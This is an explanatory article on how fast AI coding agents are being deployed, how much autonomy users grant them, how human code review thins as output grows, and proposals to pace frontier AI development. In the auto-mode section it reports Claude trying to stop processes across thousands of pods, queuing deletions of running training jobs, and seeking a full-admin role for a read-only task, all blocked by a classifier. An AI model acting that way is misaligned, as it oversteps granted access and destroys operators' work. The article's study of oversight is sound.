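# The speed of AI deployment: code and decisions with limited human review, and the case for pacing

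## What deployment speed means

Deployment speed is the rate at which people put artificial intelligence (AI) systems to real use. The users may be the public, paying customers, or the staff of the company that built the system. Staff use, called internal deployment, often begins before anyone outside the company has access, and it can include work on the company's next model. Deployment speed now involves more than user numbers because AI systems act as well as answer. A coding agent, for example, edits files, runs commands and tests, and proposes finished changes to software. Anyone who installs one must decide on its delegated autonomy, which is how much it may do before a person approves, corrects or stops it.

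Someone who complains that AI is moving too fast may mean training runs, product launches, an employer's purchases of AI tools, or a setting that lets an agent act without asking for approval. A remedy for one of these may do nothing about the others.

### Four speeds

Capability growth is the rate at which the best models gain new abilities. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that four years earlier models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the big AI developers. What models could produce four years earlier is a matter of capability, but how much of the code they write now also depends on how the companies chose to use them.

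A developer can train a model quickly and release it slowly, or not release it at all, so launch dates are a poor guide to which models the developer's own staff already use.

Adoption is how many people and organisations use AI. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) cites a Microsoft estimate that 17.8% of the world's working-age population uses AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures adoption more narrowly, in open-source code for AI research. The share of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) in which it detected AI authorship rose from zero in early 2024 to 17% by the second quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, because programmers can use AI without leaving a trace.

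Neither percentage measures the speed of delegation, which concerns how much users let the AI do. Delegation can change without a new model or a new customer. Suppose a bank gives its programmers the strongest model on the market, but only in a chat window. The model suggests a fix, and a programmer reads it and enters the parts worth keeping by hand. Meanwhile, a small retailer runs last year's cheaper model as an agent that can alter the web shop overnight and put the changes live. The bank is ahead on capability and the retailer on delegation, and the retailer is more likely to suffer damage from a change nobody approved. The retailer got ahead on delegation by changing a setting, and the bank could upgrade its model without delegating anything more.

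Anthropic looked for this kind of gap among users of its coding agent, Claude Code. It concluded that people give models less latitude than the models can handle, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The study compared a capability estimate from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, with the time agents ran before they paused or a user stepped in. METR's estimate was about five hours, measured by how long the task would take a human. The comparison is loose because an agent may finish five hours of human work in far less time, so a short session does not necessarily mean the user was cautious. Still, the study supports measuring what models can do separately from what users let them do.

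### How a software change reaches its users

Delegation is easiest to observe in software, because professional teams already send changes through a series of gates. They keep a shared body of code, often on a hosting service such as GitHub, and usually forbid direct edits to the main copy. A typical change goes through these steps:

1. **Writing.** A programmer or an agent edits a separate copy of the code. An agent may stop to ask before it runs a command or alters a file (a permission prompt), and the user can refuse, or simply watch and break in.
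2. **Pull request.** The author proposes the change to the team, with the old and new lines side by side. A colleague can object at this point that the change should not exist at all.
3. **Automated checks.** Software builds the program and runs tests on it. A team can make these checks compulsory, although under the rules in GitHub's *About protected branches* a check with the status "skipped" also satisfies the requirement.
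4. **Review.** Another person reads the change, comments, and accepts it or sends it back. At Google, by the company's own account, reviewers accept a change by marking it "looks good to me". One such mark is enough by default, but the author must also resolve every comment and obtain the required approvals, including one that covers correctness and comprehension.
5. **Merge.** The change joins the main copy. Organisations often demand a minimum number of approving reviews before this step, as Microsoft's *Branch protections rules and review requirements* explains, and they can limit who may carry it out.
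6. **Production.** The company puts the new version in front of users. Staff can hold it back, try it on a small share of traffic, or restore the old version if something breaks.

Teams can configure each gate. Before November 2021, a GitHub team that required pull requests also had to require approving reviews. GitHub's *Require pull requests without requiring reviews* (2021) announced that teams could now require only the pull request, which suited those that wanted to record changes or trigger automated tests without delaying the merge. A company can therefore truthfully report that all its code goes through pull requests even if nobody reads some of them.

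An author can add edits after a reviewer has approved the earlier ones. GitHub has one setting that cancels the approval when this happens and another that requires approval of the latest edits. These settings probably matter more when the author is an agent that can produce a new version in seconds.

### Where the person stands

What human review can prevent depends on when it happens. With *approval before each action*, the agent does nothing until a person says yes. Claude Code works this way by default. In theory, this gives the person the most control, but the agent's progress then depends on how quickly and patiently they answer the prompts.

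With *supervision and a power to interrupt*, the agent goes ahead by default and the person steps in when something looks wrong. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes a user who hands over a bounded task and stays nearby, mostly uninvolved but able to interrupt, and says software engineering is now centred on this way of working. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports a similar shift, with experienced users approving fewer individual actions and interrupting more often. This works only if the person notices problems in time, which is a different skill from approving or rejecting each action.

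*Checking afterwards* means a person examines the result once the action has taken effect. Its value depends on whether anyone can undo the action. A team can usually restore an earlier version of a program, but it cannot recall a leaked customer file.

One piece of work can involve all three positions. A programmer may let an agent edit freely in a separate copy of the code, interrupt it once when it goes wrong, and then read the pull request before the merge. That review happens after the agent's edits but before the code reaches production, so it is both a later check on the edits and prior approval of what customers receive. When a company says that a human oversees its AI, it is useful to ask which action the human oversees, and whether they do so before or after it happens.

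An approval step does not guarantee a human approver either. Osmani describes a feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that passes final approval of certain actions to a separate reviewer agent.

### Pacing, pause, ban and staged release

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The frontier here means the most capable models and the work on their successors. In the letter, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option of slowing down later but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*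 also noted that the letter did not call for a stop or a pause.

Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development or deployment so that checks and institutions can keep up, while the work continues. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) took up the term in September and specified that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. The introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self improvement* uses the word more loosely, for any intentional slowing of AI development.

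A pause is a complete stop to some activity, for a set time or until a condition is met. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) proposes a pause in which the United States would halt AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American work would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. A ban, unlike a pause, has no built-in end and stays in force until someone lifts it.

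The choice between slowing and stopping depends partly on how well anyone can see the danger. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, recalls an earlier analogy of a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In that analogy, Amodei's plan was to slow to 50 km/h. Häggström thinks the driver should stop, and after reading the plan's details, estimates that it would slow the car only to 85. The analogy can't settle whether to slow or stop, because it assumes that the edge is both close and invisible. It does clarify the disagreement, since a driver who expects to see the edge in time has a reason to slow down and keep going.

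Staged release is a more modest measure. The developer gives a new model to a small group, watches what happens, and then widens access. This slows release and perhaps adoption, but it does not necessarily slow capability growth, because training can continue and the developer's own staff may use the model to its full capacity while outsiders wait.

Real proposals mix these categories. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause in AI development but suggests a waiting period. As Lifland quotes the proposal, perhaps 60 to 90 days would have to pass before anyone could use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. This would pause one use of the model, which amounts to pacing for AI development as a whole, and customers could still use the model from the first day.

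### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal scholars were already using the word "pacing" before the debate over AI deployment. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) describes a "pacing problem", in which law and ethics change more slowly than the technologies they are supposed to govern. Marchant's chapter attributes the gap both to the acceleration of science and technology and to the slowing of legislatures, agencies and courts over recent decades. One of the examples is American air pollution law. Congress tied a set of legal requirements to the ozone standard of the day and made no allowance for a new one, although the same statute required the regulator to update the standard periodically.

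Such lags can be long. Torreggiani and colleagues write that industrialists in the steam age argued that rapid innovation made rules obsolete, and that deadly boiler explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s.

Marchant proposed ways to help the law catch up or stay current, including faster rule-making, compulsory periodic reviews, and sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it. Supporters of pacing in 2026 instead want to slow the technology, as they doubt that the law can move quickly enough. Amodei observes in his June essay that AI may change beyond recognition in the several years that Congress can take to act.

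Faster institutions would still face a difficulty that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can still redirect it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018), because businesses, habits and other technologies have grown up around it. Collingridge advised preferring choices that can be corrected and keeping alternatives open. For a company with coding agents, that might mean keeping enough engineers who understand the code to carry on if the agents had to be switched off.

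The dilemma has exceptions. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, treats knowledge and control as separate conditions and finds cases where one made up for weakness in the other. Regulators managed many pollutants, even those from new machines, because the physics and chemistry were familiar. The rare disasters in civil aviation and nuclear power were hard to predict, but a limited number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection. The article lists diffuse and weakly defined technological capabilities among the hard cases, and general-purpose AI seems to fit that description.

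Only a few companies build frontier models, so a government would know whom to regulate, but the worst risks are poorly understood. These include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Everyday delegation of work to AI presents roughly the opposite problem. Defective code is an old problem with known remedies, but a vast number of workplaces each decide who checks it.

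That may be one reason why many of the 2026 proposals, including the employees' letter and the waiting period, aim at capability growth and internal deployment. Much of the evidence on thin human review, however, concerns everyday delegation. *Comprehension Audits* examined open-source AI research code and found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, although the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its developers to double their output, and found that the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. A 90-day wait before the next model could start work on its successor would not, by itself, restore those reviews.

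## How much autonomy coding agents are given

The share of new code that AI writes, which company heads like to quote, is a weak measure of how much autonomy coding agents are given, because it can be the same whether engineers read every AI-written line or none. Usage logs and product settings are better evidence, although most of the published data come from Anthropic and cover one product, Claude Code.

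### The share of code written by AI

In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. The share had reached 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has put his company's share at 80%, a figure cited in *Comprehension Audits*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's Risk Report in August described the share only as a "large majority", as quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

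The average software team was far from this at the start of 2026. DX, a firm that studies programmers' productivity, asks programmers how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) gives an average of 27.4% for the first quarter across more than 500 organisations, up from 22% the quarter before. Even daily AI users put their share at only 30.8%. The next quarter, the average was 51.9% across more than 400 companies, according to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026).

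Part of that jump may come from the measurement. In its second-quarter analysis, DX counted code that AI generated "without major human rewrites", and treated the answers as estimates of how much coding work people hand to AI, not of how many lines it produces. DX also warns that programmers may overstate their use if they think it counts towards their performance, and may overlook code from fully autonomous agents. Some of the increase is probably real, though. DX's automatic records from the same companies show that the median pull request grew from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026, and AI tends to write longer code than people do. That extra length also inflates AI's share of code when the share is measured in lines.

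Small differences in wording can change these numbers a lot. Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they committed in 2025. DX's average for the last quarter of that year was 22%. The two firms surveyed different people, but much of the gap is probably because Sonar counted code that AI helped with as well as code it wrote.

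In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. That autumn he told an interviewer that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams, "not uniformly". Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked the forecast in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and estimated that AI wrote around 50% of merged lines across the whole company. The share came close to 90% only if the count included all code that was of any use, including scripts run once and thrown away.

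Anthropic now distinguishes between two counts of the code Claude writes. Its 80% figure covers lines merged to production, while its leaders' estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code. Both counts are legitimate, but the wider one is a poor guide to how much AI-written code reaches customers, because a throwaway script never has to pass through a pull request. Anthropic explains the difference in a footnote, and The Decoder used the larger number in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic calls the 80% conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically.

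A high share of AI-written code is also poor evidence that programmers are working much faster. If a programmer writes 1,000 lines a week by hand and has an agent add 9,000 lines of charts and small tools that nobody would have bothered to make before, AI's share is 90%, but the programmer's original work goes no faster. For this reason, Redwood Research guessed that a 90% share at Anthropic would mean less than a doubling of engineers' productivity. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In its March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output, which the company thinks was also somewhat too high.

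Definitions explain only part of the gap between the AI developers and everyone else. Staff at a developer can use its strongest model before customers can, and they have a reason to use their own product heavily, if only to test it. DX suspected that most teams elsewhere had not yet adapted their habits to the much better models of late 2025. Any single agent's share of public code is still modest. Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, or 2.6 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

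### How long agents run, and who decides

Anthropic's February 2026 study of its users, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, measured autonomy by time. It divided the work into turns, which start when Claude begins working and end when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

Claude's median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th also stayed roughly flat. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Users were therefore giving Claude much longer runs, but only in a tiny fraction of turns.

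Clock time is an imperfect measure of autonomy, even for the long runs. A faster model or an agent that splits its task among several helpers can finish sooner with the same freedom, and a stuck process can make a turn longer without any increase in trust. When Anthropic sorted users' reasons for interrupting Claude, 17% of interruptions were in the category of Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much. Claude also ends many turns itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches, and it asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

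Permission settings are more direct evidence. People with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them on full auto-approve, which lets Claude act without asking first. Among people with at least 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as trust that builds gradually. But the data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start, and more cautious people may have dropped out before reaching 750 sessions.

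Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were still monitoring the agent. That is plausible, since users who approve each step can refuse the bad ones and rarely need to interrupt. But longer turns also give users more to object to. In a later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each prompt from an expert in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. If experienced users resemble those experts, they may have interrupted no more often per action than beginners did.

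The later study, which covered about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, comes closer to measuring delegation because it records who made the decisions. It separates planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) from execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users kept most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions itself.

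Both studies used Claude to classify what happened in the sessions. Their Claude Code figures exclude non-interactive use, in which an agent runs without a person at the keyboard. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. The excluded sessions probably include some of the most autonomous ones.

The February study gives a rough view of that wider activity through Anthropic's API, which lets other companies' software use Anthropic's models. Humans had some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, because approving every step becomes less practical as the steps multiply. Anthropic treats these shares as upper limits because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of actions irreversible, though nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are comparatively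 easy to undo.

There is little comparable data from other sources. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* links Claude Code logs to GitHub records and defines a turn in much the same way, but it too focuses on the top percentile and on the same agent.

### Testing the "deployment overhang"

The February study described a "significant deployment overhang", in which models could handle more than users let them do. If this gap is real, delegation could rise quickly just because people change their habits, and slower model releases would do little to prevent that.

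One of Anthropic's arguments for an overhang is that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. It infers that users' trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed to the growth. But the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and Anthropic suggested that this was because the user base had doubled and people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If changes in users and projects can shorten the longest turns, they may also have contributed to the earlier growth, especially over the holidays. So the smooth growth is compatible with an overhang but isn't strong evidence of one.

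Anthropic also compared METR's five-hour estimate with the 99.9th percentile turn, which lasted about 42 minutes. The first figure measures human time and the second measures machine time. Five hours is also the task length at which the model succeeds only half the time, and a user who expects an agent to fail half of such tasks has good reason to check on it early. In addition, METR tests models in idealised conditions, where mistakes have no real consequences.

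The best evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff, because it covers task success as well as human intervention. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But better models arrived during those months, so staff may have stepped in less because there was less to correct. To test whether models can handle more autonomy than they are given, Anthropic would need to give one model different amounts of freedom on similar tasks and compare the results.

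There was probably some overhang in early 2026. Many users were approving routine commands one at a time, and most of those commands would have been harmless without approval. The study doesn't show how large the overhang was, or that people could safely have left a model alone for five hours.

### Auto mode becomes the default

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default required the user's approval before each action. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October, the company said that most of its other Claude apps would follow on the same plans within a week. Enterprise customers could opt in, and Anthropic promised to notify their administrators before changing their default.

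In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each action before Claude takes it and either allows or blocks it. The classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually tries a safer route or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

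Many users had already loosened the old system themselves. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let Claude run some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. Few of these rules were narrow. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything that ran through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can also delete files or send data elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

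Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at least once used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. This figure overstates how many routinely worked without checks. 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, which is a better measure of everyday practice.

Users approved 97% of the prompts that appeared, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. This fits the June study, in which people kept most of the planning and delegated most of the execution. It also suggests that users were still paying some attention. Anthropic defended the new default partly by citing a test in which auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did.

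Auto mode's effect on autonomy depends on which setting a user had before. Users who approved every command lose their veto over each step, while those who ran in bypass mode become more restricted. Auto mode also suspends the broad rules that people had written for themselves. Anthropic did not change fixed defaults, and people who had chosen some other default would see at most a one-time invitation to switch, so the users who had most deliberately removed the checks could keep working without them.

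The change also makes auto-approval unreliable as a measure of trust. In February users had to choose it, but many now get something close to it by default. If later studies find a higher rate of unprompted action, part of the rise will come from Anthropic's decision about the default.

Among Team and Enterprise customers, auto mode users complete about 25% more pull requests, although people who chose auto mode early may have been more productive anyway. Nuro, one of the companies Anthropic names, runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished pull requests in the morning. Another customer, Gusto, adopted auto mode because engineers tired of prompts were turning to bypass mode. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May have included at least one blocked action.

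How much autonomy a model can handle depends partly on what will catch its mistakes, which a capability score alone does not include. Anthropic's internal examples are therefore relevant to the overhang too. In one long session, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of chips. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier stopped both actions.

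Codex offers a similar choice between Auto-review, its automated reviewer, and Full Access, which Anthropic treats as the counterpart of its own bypass mode. The most autonomous setups in either product don't need a user to request each task. Osmani describes a coordinating agent that takes jobs from a backlog or schedule and involves a person only when something fails.

### AI's part in research at the labs

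In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, based on August data, and published the figure with three measurements of the pace of AI development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or higher, according to *Comprehension Audits*.

These terms come from a scale that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, proposed in June in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that breaks American jobs into tasks. Epoch AI did the same for AI research, listing more than 60 tasks, such as watching a training run for problems, and rating each from 0 to 5.

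| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI contributes nothing. |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is sometimes handy, for example for looking things up, but the work goes on as before. |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task. A person does most of the steering and reviews everything. |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction. A person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. |
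| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request. A person supervises, corrects and approves. |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. |

This scale measures delegation better than the share of code does, because each level describes what the person still does. However, Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", and the line between collaborating and leading depends on how closely somebody thinks they directed the work. A percentage of "work" also depends on how the tasks are weighted. If Claude leads many small jobs while people lead the few that decide what the next model looks like, Claude's role will look larger in a simple count of tasks than in one weighted by importance.

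In an April 2026 project, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents lead research on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

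Choosing a direction remains harder for Claude. Anthropic took 129 moments in real research sessions where the human had gone off course, and had its models propose a next step. A separate Claude, which was shown how each session ended, rated the proposal from Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model at the time, above the human's choice in 64% of cases. For 127 other moments, where the human had made a strong choice, it rated the models' proposals higher only about 20% of the time.

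METR provided an outside check in November, after an investigation from August to October that drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, AI was mainly helping researchers work faster and could not yet produce major advances on its own in the most important parts of training. METR thought that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 to AI. Outsiders can't fully test these conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

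Anthropic's staff informally report a far larger effect, a roughly twelvefold boost from internal models. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how both figures can be right. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better models come from more computing power as well as better research, so if only research accelerates, it has to go perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Research in turn depends on experiments as well as people. In a simple model where computing for experiments and human labour matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to about ten times. Cotra says the true number could be substantially higher or lower. The calculation shows how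 AI could take over much of researchers' daily work while models improve only twice as fast.

At the "leads" level, a person still has to approve the output, but the definition doesn't require that person to understand it. *Comprehension Audits* makes this objection and quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also cites a July post by Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, which set out steps in a company's adoption of AI and placed Anthropic on the third, "pushing toward 4". On the third step, people manage an automated process and step in only for exceptions. On the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them.

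## What happens to code review when output doubles

A mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses is one of the best-documented cases of how an order to double output affects human review. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave the engineers twelve months to double their productivity with AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company then gave its records to outside researchers, whose study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

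The company was young and keen on AI, and it did not cap what its developers could spend on AI tools. Spending on Claude Code alone rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. These conditions were unusually good for the experiment, so the gains are probably near the top of what a company could have expected at the time.

### How much of the rise came from AI

Between January and April 2025, active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026, ten months after the order, they opened 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. That comparison can't show how much AI contributed, because the company may have changed in other ways over the same period. Comparing AI users with non-users would be worse, because early adopters were far more productive even before they adopted AI.

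The researchers instead compared each developer with the same developer's earlier output. This works because people started using AI in different months, and 113 of the 564 developers in the main analysis had no recorded use. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, an increase by a factor of 1.5. Over the same months, developers without AI go from 20 to 24, a factor of 1.2. The researchers assume that the adopter's output would have risen by the same factor of 1.2 without AI, and they attribute the remaining factor of 1.25 (1.5 divided by 1.2) to AI. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. It depends on the two groups' output following parallel trends without AI, and the adopters' output was not pulling away in the months before they adopted.

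The main estimate from this method is that AI use had multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 by April 2026. A small part of the gain came immediately after adoption, and the rest built up with use. The second part is less certain because high output may partly explain heavy use. Developers who ship a lot of code also accumulate a lot of AI-written code.

The true effect could be smaller or larger than 1.46. Some stricter methods, which never use people who have already adopted AI as the comparison group, give an average effect below 1.2 times that is not clearly distinguishable from no effect. But the main method removes anything that raised everyone's output at once, which could include benefits of AI that spread through the whole company. The comparison group was also not free of AI, since about a third of the developers with no recorded AI use had opened at least one pull request that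 the company labelled as AI-made.

Splitting changes into smaller pull requests doesn't seem to explain the increase, although a target like this encourages it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. People didn't work many more days either, as the average rose from 14 active days a month to 15. Some of the extra lines may be padding, and the records don't measure how useful each line was. Adoption raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which could be chance.

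### Who read the changes

The company was also growing, so its total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold from the early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Automated reviewers filled most of the gap. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with human review fell from 89% to 68%.

The human reviews that remained were also less likely to include written comments. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at around half. Nearly all of the decline in human review was therefore in reviews with written comments.

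Percentages understate the change because the total was growing so fast. For every 100 pull requests in the baseline months, the company's figures imply roughly the following:

| | Baseline | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Silent human approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |

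The ninefold increase assumes that the 89% review rate applies to January to April 2025, the baseline for volume. The study doesn't give the months for that rate, and small differences in it change the result a lot because so few pull requests went unreviewed at the start. The increase would be between sixfold and sevenfold if people had reviewed 85% of pull requests from January to April, and more than twelvefold if they had reviewed 92%.

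The table also shows that reviewers were working harder, with 1.5 times as many people handling about 2.4 times as many pull requests. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers' capacity for close reading was limited, and that they met the extra demand mainly by approving more pull requests without comment.

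A pull request without human review could still have had an automated one. Automated review covered 84% of pull requests, so at most 16% went through with neither kind. At the start, the maximum was 11%. Since both figures are upper limits, it is unclear whether the share of completely unchecked changes rose. But the company deploys its pull requests automatically, so a change could reach customers without a second person having looked at it.

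Pull requests with the AI label were just as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge, without needing more rounds of revision. The records therefore offer no evidence that reviewers were approving AI-written code with less scrutiny. Human review declined for labeled and unlabeled pull requests alike as volume grew. Part of this decline was a management decision, because late in the period the company also began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

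With that decision, the company shortened waiting times by sending fewer changes through careful human review, which itself remained slower than before the surge. The researchers tracked the time within which 90% of pull requests went from first edit to merge. It peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For pull requests that received written human comments, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

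### What a flat revert rate can miss

Quality did not visibly decline. Developers merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and later reverted (undid) about the same share. They were less likely to revert AI-labelled pull requests than others by the same author, though developers may have used AI more for safer changes.

The researchers also checked whether the developer of each merged pull request opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. Bug fixes were 5.3 percentage points more common after AI-labelled changes, but new features were also 4.8 points more common, so those developers were probably just busier. After the researchers adjusted for this, the difference in bug fixes was only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

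These results are evidence against the prediction that unreviewed AI code would cause a sudden collapse in quality within weeks, but they are much weaker evidence that the missing reviews didn't matter. Developers revert a change only if someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. A flaw that exposes customer records may cause no trouble until an attacker finds it, and code that is hard to maintain may never lead to a revert. Some faults may also take longer to find when fewer people read the code.

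The test for later repairs is also imprecise. About 45% of pull requests were followed within a week by a fix from the same author in the same repository, whether or not the two were related. A modest increase in faulty changes could go undetected among so many fixes, and the test misses any fault that a colleague repaired.

Even if the rate of bad changes was constant, their number rose with output. With three times as many pull requests, the same revert rate means three times as many reverts. The total number of failures, rather than the rate, affects customers and the staff who have to deal with them. Bug fixes also grew faster than pull requests overall. The study estimates that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes grew by a factor of 2.6 and pull requests by 1.8. The data don't show whether developers were clearing old faults or repairing new ones.

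### Review rates on GitHub

A single company with an explicit target may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examines 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. It compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents left detectable traces, with October 2025 to June 2026. The 8.1-point gap between AI-assisted and other pull requests comes from this paper, and it disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor.

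The unweighted rate counts every pull request equally, so projects that merge very many of them dominate the result. The weighted rate counts each project in proportion to its number of core programmers. Suppose a project with 20 core programmers reviews 90 of its 100 AI-assisted pull requests, while a project with two reviews 30 of its 100. The unweighted rate is 60%, but the weighted rate is about 85%. In the data for June 2026, people reviewed 71% of AI-assisted pull requests and 79% of the others by the unweighted rate. By the weighted rate, they reviewed 78% of both.

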